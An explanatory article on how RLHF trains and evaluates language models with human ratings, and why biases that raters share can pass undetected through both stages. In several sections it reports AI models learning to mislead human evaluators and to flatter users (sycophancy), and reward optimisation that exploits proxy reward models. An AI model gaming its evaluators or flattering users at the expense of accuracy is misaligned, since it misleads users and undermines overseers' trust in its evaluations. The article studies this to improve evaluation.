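# The evaluation paradox: using human judgement to check whether AI systems match human preferences

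## How human judgement is used to train AI systems and to test them

The evaluation paradox is a problem in testing AI systems. Companies train chatbots and similar systems on people's judgements of their answers, then usually check whether the training worked by asking people to judge the systems' answers again. If the people who judge in training and in testing tend to make the same mistake, the system can learn it, and the testers will count it as a success.

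"Evaluation paradox" is not a settled term. Related work calls the problem circularity, or treats it as a question of validity, meaning whether a test supports the claims people make from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an instance of Goodhart's law, which here means that human approval becomes a less accurate measure once training aims at it. AI development also relies on human judgement beyond training and testing. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds human judgement at every stage of the work, from curating the training data to auditing systems and overseeing them in use. It adds that researchers have done very little to examine the psychology of those judgements.

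### Training on raters' choices

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, illustrates this with a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a raw model, continued it by naming George W. Bush, then produced text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

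Nobody knows how to write a general rule for what makes the second kind of answer better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses choices made by raters, people who judge or compare a system's answers. A rater looks at two answers to the same request and picks one, which is much easier than writing a good answer.

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made out of its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

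1. Raters wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user types in).
2. For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine of the system's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each a record of which answer the rater put higher. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer raters will like.
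3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No rater takes part in this step. The researchers also penalised the model for straying far from its step-one version, because a system that pushes hard on an imitation of raters' taste will find the places where the imitation is poor.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. A standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two such numbers into a prediction about the rater's choice:

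P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. In this example, it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty, which is all that "learning human preferences" means at this stage.

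The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 73%. The scores therefore have no zero point that separates good answers from bad ones. The data don't separate them either because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of the pair, and both may be wrong.

A single number per answer also cannot represent every pattern of choices. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes the same point about reward models in general. This limits how well scores can represent a group, even if no rater ever makes a mistake.

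RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers increasingly use that check as the training signal. AI models also supply much of the feedback that people once gave. But Lambert reports that the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people still have to create benchmarks and their correct answers.

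### Testing by asking raters again

The simplest test repeats the kind of comparison used in training. Raters see an answer from the new system beside one from a baseline, and the new system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus three points. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

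Public arenas also collect human judgements, using volunteers. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users enter any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Arena uses these votes to rank models, but they can also be used for training. Wen and colleagues built one of their reward models from Chatbot Arena votes.

Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers often use a model judge, an AI model that scores or compares other models' answers. Model judges have their own biases, and developers justify using them by checking how well they agree with people. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, a 2026 paper on training with circular preferences, reports a Cohen's kappa of about 0.77 between GPT-4o-mini and one human evaluator on 500 pairs of answers from AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used automatic benchmark. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance,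 with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the two would agree half the time by chance, 0.77 means they agreed on roughly 88% of pairs. Other judges from the same GPT family gave consistent rankings. These results are useful evidence that the judge can replace this evaluator, but they don't show whether the evaluator was right.

Benchmarks are also validated against human judgement. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, propose testing how well a model judges other answers instead of evaluating its own. They argue that this works because the resulting ranking of models captures human preferences at least as well as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do. Even when developers add many automatic steps, evaluation still tends to depend on human raters.

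### The InstructGPT evaluation

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors as raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they ranked answers the way the researchers did. The same team then supplied the training comparisons and carried out the main evaluation. This made the main evaluation highly circular, because the model was judged by the people whose choices it had learned from, and they had been selected partly for agreeing with the researchers.

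Ouyang and colleagues took several steps to make their evaluation of InstructGPT more independent of its training. They tested it on prompts from customers whose prompts had not been used in training. They told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also hired a second group of raters, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

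In a related experiment, InstructGPT's developers split the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had learned from. This small drop, together with the second group's judgements, is decent evidence that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of forty individuals.

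The second group's agreement with the first is little evidence that either group was right. Both groups came from the same vendors and did the same kind of paid work. If people in both tend to mistake fluent answers for accurate ones, the second group will repeat the first group's error. Agreement within each group has the same limit, since two raters may agree because they both know the answer or because the same thing misled them both. Training raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and the second group 77%, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high for such a complex task. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agreement between raters as often too low on complex reasoning and coding.

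Other measurements in the InstructGPT study were more mixed than the win rate. On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters supplied those labels too, but they were answering a narrower question that they could check against the text. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction. It did not improve on GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, which use the model's probabilities instead of raters.

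One InstructGPT failure shows how raters' judgements can shape a model's behaviour. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that raters may therefore have rewarded hedging, which the reward model then learned to reward too. They noticed the problem by using the model and reading its answers, and the win rate had not revealed it.

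### Three quantities, and a suitcase

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that are often all called "preference". The intended standard is what the evaluators want to measure, such as whether a program works or an answer is correct. Human approval is what raters say about an answer under ordinary working conditions, usually alone and short of time. The reward model's score is a prediction of that approval.

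Each quantity replaces the one before it because it costs less to obtain, and faults in one carry over to the next. Raters under time pressure use shortcuts and miss subtle errors, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same shortcuts. A system can then go wrong in two ways. It may exploit a flaw in the reward model to earn high scores for answers that any rater would reject, which the next round of human testing catches. Or it may earn high scores for wrong answers that raters approve of, which human testing will not catch unless the testers are better judges than the raters who supplied the training data.

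Researchers mostly rely on human judgement even for the intended standard. Wen and colleagues note that it typically comes from experts working without a time limit, often several of them together. In practice, then, comparing approval with the standard often means comparing hurried human judgement with careful human judgement.

In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is the degree to which it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose a traveller packs a suitcase to an airline's limit of 23 kg, using a bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too low. The scale shows 23 kg every time, so it is perfectly reliable, but at the airport the suitcase weighs 25 kg. Weighing it again at home would not have revealed the error, and neither would a second scale from the same faulty batch. Similarly, a second group of raters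 can fail to reveal the first group's errors if it makes the same ones.

A measurement can be valid for one claim and not for another. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that the further a claim reaches beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. An 85% win rate strongly supports the claim that people similar to OpenAI's contractors prefer InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but it is much weaker support for the claim that InstructGPT's answers are more often true. Preference and accuracy don't always rise together in practice. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites an experiment in which training on selected conversations raised a model's score with a GPT-4 judge but barely changed its score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

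### The paradox and its two forms

The argument can now take a more exact form.

1. Developers train a system to give answers that raters approve of.
2. On some questions raters' approval departs from the intended standard, and most raters depart from it in the same direction. This is a shared bias.
3. Training towards approval therefore makes answers that profit from the shared bias more common.
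4. Evaluators test the system by asking for the approval of raters who have the same bias.
5. So the test counts those answers as improvements, and a higher score cannot by itself show whether the system has moved towards the standard or towards the bias.

The "paradox" is perhaps better described as a limit on what one kind of evidence can establish, since it involves no contradiction. The first premise describes RLHF. The fourth describes a common habit, which Wen and colleagues attribute to a lack of alternatives. The second and third are empirical, and how far they hold will vary by task. The conclusion does not mean that the score is wrong. InstructGPT may well have been better than GPT-3 in most of the ways its makers cared about, but the win rate alone could not establish that.

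The nature of the problem depends on the kind of standard. When the standard is factual, such as whether a program runs or a date is correct, the right answer does not depend on the rater's judgement. Raters can still be wrong, but their mistakes can in principle be discovered.

In the other form, the standard is what people want. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. The paradox still applies here, because although raters can hardly be wrong about which poem they like, developers seldom want to know only what those raters liked at that moment. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three targets for training: carrying out instructions, answering in the way people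 prefer, and following the values of humanity as a whole. A win rate most directly measures the second. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be wrong about their own values, but a rater can certainly be wrong about what someone else wants. OpenAI's raters had not written most of the prompts they judged and had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues add that a paying customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which the people on the platform may not want.

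Many requests mix the two forms. Someone asking about a medicine needs the right dose and may also want a gentle tone, and a rater comparing two replies records a single choice that covers both.

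## Why collecting more ratings does not remove an error the raters share

If raters responded to quality alone, their choices would depart from the intended standard only by random error. One extra term in the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters who also respond to something else:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δq + b·Δs)

Δq is how much better A is than B by the intended standard. Δs is how much more A has of some surface trait, such as length or a confident tone, and b is the weight raters give that trait. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses this model, with a separate b for each rater, to study how raters' biases pass into language models.

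Suppose all raters have b = 0.8. A developer tunes a system so that its answers always have the trait but are no better than before, which makes Δq = 0 and Δs = 1. Raters then choose the tuned system's answer with probability σ(0.8), or about 69%. The developer will probably report this win rate as a large improvement, although quality has not changed.

Collecting more ratings only makes the developer more certain of this figure. The standard error of a win rate p, measured with n independent ratings, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 ratings it is 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.5, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 68% to 70%. Unbiased raters would have produced 50%, which is about 40 of these smaller standard errors below the measured rate. A million ratings would make the interval ten times narrower still, but would not move its centre closer to 50%.

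### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging does remove biases that point in opposite directions. If half the raters have b = 0.8 and the other half have b = −0.8, the first half choose the tuned system 69% of the time and the second half 31%, so the overall win rate is exactly 50%. The biases cancel slightly less completely when the answers also differ in quality. With Δq = 0.5, unbiased raters would choose the better answer 62% of the time and the mixed group would choose it 61% of the time, so the mixed group's ratings slightly understate the difference but still favor the better answer.

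Something similar happens in training. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a language model can reproduce the raters' average bias, which depends only on the answer, but not the differences between raters' biases, because it has no information about who rated each answer.

Shared bias and correlated errors are separate problems that are easy to confuse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through both. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements under conditions that raise their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 points. The average preference then moves by 3 points, whether or not the raters' errors are correlated. Correlation affects the precision of the estimate. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Near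 a win rate of 50%, the standard error is then about 7 points instead of 1.6. A developer who ignores the correlation will report too narrow an interval. Correcting for it widens the interval but does not remove the 3-point bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a cause for such a shift. Raters who work for long periods under strain, for instance on distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Raters with the same employer and schedule may change together. They have a plan for an audit to test this hypothesis but no data yet. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

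They predict that, if the hypothesis is right, models will become more validating mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness, whereas general training towards a warm tone should affect all prompts about equally. The hypothesis loses support if raters' choices stay stable over time once an auditor allows for changes in topic, model and instructions. The most direct test is whether raters' taste for validation grows with their exposure, but this needs records that only the companies and their vendors hold. The arithmetic of the 3-point shift holds whatever the cause, even if this hypothesis is wrong.

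*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats feedback as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information about what people value. If that capacity is fixed, collecting more data cannot reduce the error below a certain floor. Once a model has learned what it can about people's values from the feedback, further training can still improve its fit by matching patterns in the feedback process itself, such as raters' preference for answers that agree with them.

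### Why held-out ratings favour the biased model

Developers usually check a reward model on ratings held out of its training. This is a good way to find out whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but it does not detect a bias the raters share, because the held-out ratings contain the same bias. The check can even lead developers to choose the worse of two reward models.

In a pair where answer A is worse than B by 0.5 but has the trait, Δq = −0.5 and Δs = 1. With b = 0.8, raters choose A with probability σ(0.3), about 57%. A reward model that has learned the bias scores A higher by 0.3, while one that measures quality perfectly scores A lower by 0.5. The biased model agrees with 57% of the held-out ratings and the accurate model with 43%. The biased model also has a lower average on the penalty used to train reward models, 0.68 compared with 0.76. A developer who uses either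 measure to choose between them will discard the accurate model.

The same reversal happens on any pair where the answer with the trait is worse by less than 0.8. When the gap in quality is larger, both reward models pick the better answer, but the biased model still receives a lower penalty because it predicts more accurately how often raters will choose the worse answer.

Ferrara and colleagues observed this pattern with real raters. They trained two small language models on MultiPref, a public collection of judgements by 227 people, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For one of the models, they added a term to absorb the raters' preference for longer answers. On held-out pairs where one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the unadjusted model's preferences matched the raters' 64% of the time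 and the adjusted model's 53%. On pairs of similar length, both matched about 52% of the time.

So the adjustment reduced agreement almost entirely where the answers differed in length, as the derivation predicts. This does not show that the adjusted model was better. Longer answers are sometimes more useful, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that it is impossible to distinguish a shared bias from a trait that deserves reward using votes alone.

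Held-out ratings from different people can help if those people have a different bias. A group with b = 0.2 would choose answer A only 43% of the time. Its disagreement with the first group would reveal a problem, though not which group was right. Agreement between the groups, as in the InstructGPT evaluation, would reveal much less. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that even unanimous raters may be mistaken.

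Information that the ratings lack would help correct a shared error. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses feedback that is systematically biased on a fraction of prompts. If an outside source flags those prompts, the developer can concentrate comparisons on them and resolve the error with a limited number of comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels where raters prefer fluent but wrong answers.

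### How training enlarges the bias

A bias that makes raters choose answers with a certain trait 69% of the time can produce a system that shows the trait in nearly all its answers. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k·r) and then rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward score and k is the strength of the optimisation, which grows as the penalty for moving away from the starting model gets weaker.

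Suppose the starting model shows the trait in 10% of its answers, and the reward model scores answers with the trait 0.8 higher. The trained model then shows the trait in 20% of its answers when k = 1, 55% when k = 3 and 99.7% when k = 10. Ferrara and colleagues train at a setting equivalent to k = 10, although real training usually stops well short of this theoretical end point.

They also tested the effect with sixty simulated raters, whose biases they could set. They added signatures to answers and gave the raters biases that, on average, favoured women's names. When two answers differed only in the name, the raters chose the one with the woman's name about 72% of the time. DPO raised the probability the model gave women's names from 50% to 96%.

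Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the general rule. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, but the result holds for any behaviour g that an answer may show:

change in the frequency of g = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z

The covariance is over the answers that the starting model gives to a prompt, and Z is the average of e^(k·r) over the same answers. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it tend to receive larger weights. If an answer either agrees with the user's false claim or corrects it, the formula becomes

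change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ that of correcting ones. In the example with k = 3, p is 0.1, m₁ is about 11, m₀ is 1 and Z is about 2, which gives a rise of 45 points, from 10% to 55%.

The factor p(1 − p) means that training amplifies tendencies the starting model already has. If the model almost always corrects a false claim, p is close to zero and moderate training hardly changes its behaviour. Under weak training, the change depends only on the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers, but under strong training a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate m₁, so that sycophancy rises even where correcting answers score better on average.

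The reward gap comes from pairs in which one answer agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues show that, if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer are positive. This differs slightly from raters usually preferring agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs, but only 2% of the time on a tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The strong rejection on the tenth pair brings the average log-odds just below zero, so the average reward slightly favours correction even though raters preferred agreement on nine of the ten pairs.

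They suggest that a rater may reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, as voters on Arena do, though this is still a conjecture.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers averaged a higher score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest.

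This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also limits the claim, because on most prompts optimisation pushed towards the correct answer. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of change better than its size. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty for agreeing with a user's false claim. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement and must know which claims are false, which again requires information from outside the ratings.

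### Goodhart's law and the gold reward model

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a measure can be useful at first and then fail. A model can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Starting probability | Quality | Spurious appeal | Reward |
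|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% quality and 40% spurious appeal. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look good in an ordinary check, but it gives its highest score to the worst answer. With best-of-n sampling, average quality rises from 0.74 for a single answer to 0.84 when n = 4, because the first answer is usually chosen over the second. By n = 100, the samples usually include the rare third answer, and average quality falls to 0.47, even though the average reward rises throughout.

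Researchers had often seen this rise and fall in RLHF, but measuring it with people would have taken a very large number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised language models against a proxy while tracking the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

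The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

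α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. The first formula reaches its peak at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the model is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

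Gao and colleagues interpreted the curves with a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which Goodhart's law can operate:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the true score plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for luck. If the true score and the noise both follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real.
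- Extremal: optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the training data, where the proxy no longer follows quality. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for example, and then become padded.
- Causal: the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: the model actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models they were using too weak for this, and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable systems.

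Normally distributed noise makes the gain in the gold score smaller than the gain in the proxy score, but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, later repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the starting model. Returns diminish quickly because of the logarithm, with √(log M) rising only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M increases from 600 to 300,000. They also added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and the gain still grew in nearly the same way.

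More data helped in these experiments, unlike in the case of the developer with the 69% win rate, because the gold model is correct by definition. Its labels contain no error in one case and only random error in the other, so adding more of them reduces the proxy's mistakes about what the gold model prefers. The experiments leave out the gap between raters' labels and what people actually want, which means b in the choice model is zero throughout. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

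The same limit applies to most of the remedies studied in this setting. Combining several reward models, which Aouad and colleagues mention, reduces overoptimisation, but reward models trained on the same biased ratings will tend to share the bias. Another remedy is to pause training from time to time, collect fresh ratings of the model's current answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting reinforcement learning into m such rounds would add β·d·log m to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds directly, but again uses a gold model to simulate the raters. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but if the raters still have b = 0.8, each new reward model will learn that bias again.

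## What a rater's answer records

The choice model in the previous section assumes that every rater has a view of which answer is better. But a rater who is required to choose will pick an answer even without one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before working out how to combine them.

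They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that the spread of answers changed sharply once people could say "I don't know".

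Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different problem in gambling experiments in 1971. People would choose one bet over another, then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking and construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. If this also holds for people rating chatbot answers, a pairwise comparison and a score out of 100 could rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

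### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories:

| Category | What happens | Sign in the data | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but the task requires an answer | Scores swing widely when the same item returns, on material that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change with wording or context | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
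| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task, the scale or the answer | Scores make no sense, such as a high mark for a reply that only repeats the question | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Scores stay similar over time and across wordings, fit related views and predict behaviour | Use for training |

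To tell them apart, they propose showing raters the same item again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing items that involve the same value.

Non-attitudes may be the least harmful of the failures. Suppose 80% of people with a view prefer answer A, and a fifth of the raters have no view and choose at random. A's share falls from 80% to 74%, but most raters still choose A. Constructed preferences can do more harm, because the same wording or layout may bias everyone who sees it in the same direction. But they can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, provided the variation comes from legitimate considerations and not from wording or order.

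### Inconsistency in two datasets

They tested these ideas on two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and score the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

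Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the two answers were not identical in at least 70 of the 136 pairs, and people are supposed to score different answers differently. In an appendix, they used a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and found a rate of 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

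The cleanest evidence is 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The gaps averaged 35 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a model's reply to "Hello", which was a greeting and an offer of help. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classed all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes and take this pattern as support for the categories, but they had assigned the categories partly by type of content.

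These people may not have changed their minds over time, either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, raters saw two answers from the same model, and the two could be identical. If some of the 44 cases came from such pairs, the person scored both copies in the same turn. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring on a scale is more demanding than ranking answers and adds some noise to each person's ratings. That noise may explain the smaller gaps, but it can't easily explain a jump from 10 to 100.

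PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts instead. They found seven similar pairs and judged that three contained the same request in different words. On those three, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both prompts were requests for help in pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. Raters gave an average of 80 to the version that mentioned ignoring alarms and 65 to a more technical version, and one rater gave them 100 and 0.

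Another pair of prompts, about finding security flaws in an app, produced almost as many large individual gaps, but these cancelled out, leaving average ratings of 48 and 49. The wording of the reactor prompts shifted the ratings of the group as a whole, and averaging does not remove that kind of error.

### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. This claim rests on a different measure. Language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

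inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as across prompts picked at random. The half of the raters with lower ratios rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, and less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that counting all raters equally biases harm labels towards permissiveness. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and changes mean ratings by about 13 points.

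Both effects are probably smaller than this. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the raters, and the overall mean lies midway between them, so removing one half would move it by only about 6.6 points. For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 (7.3%) changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, so filtering out inconsistent raters would have changed only about 11% of the labels.

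A more serious problem is that the ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether the rater gives the same prompt the same score twice. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from benign to dangerous. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt about crime therefore counts as perfectly consistent, while one who gives 10 to a question about crime statistics and 90 to a request for help with a burglary counts as inconsistent and has a lower average. So raters who treat a whole subject as dangerous can look both stricter and more consistent, which may explain part of the correlation.

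### What consistency can establish

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rating can be consistent without being valid. They give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will pick the more informative of two answers today and again next month. The choice stays the same if the order is swapped or the question is reworded, as long as the rater understands the new wording the same way. This rater also takes the same position across different items, and so passes all four tests. The preference is genuine, but it doesn't measure which answer would comfort a distressed user, if that is what the developer wanted to know.

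In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a question has measurement invariance if it works the same way for different groups of people. Researchers can test for this with differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether people from different groups answer a question differently despite being alike in the trait it is meant to measure. They can also interview raters about how they understood the question. But if nearly every rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, comparing groups will not reveal it.

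People with firm values can also fail a consistency test, because the right score may depend on facts the task leaves out. A psychiatrist who rated chatbot answers for another study pointed out that the same reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, so raters have to imagine the recipient. Someone who imagines a different patient the second time will give a different score without any change in values. A filter for inconsistent raters would remove this person along with someone who clicks at random.

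A filter can also penalise raters for noticing real differences. Ghafouri and colleagues treat two app-security prompts as equivalent, but only one of them rules out exploiting the flaws. Elsewhere in the same analysis, they count a stated safety purpose as a reason for a lower harm rating.

These results don't show whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model. On PluriHarms it would make the labels stricter, but whether stricter labels are better depends on what is harmful, which consistency scores don't measure. Developers also couldn't easily screen people in advance, since age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted who would be inconsistent.

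### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The psychiatrist's remark comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether experts agree when they judge answers carefully. Four language models answered invented messages about mental health. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together learning and practising eight five-point scales, such as correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm. Each then worked alone and scored all 360 answers on every scale, without knowing which model had written which answer. The researchers interviewed them afterwards.

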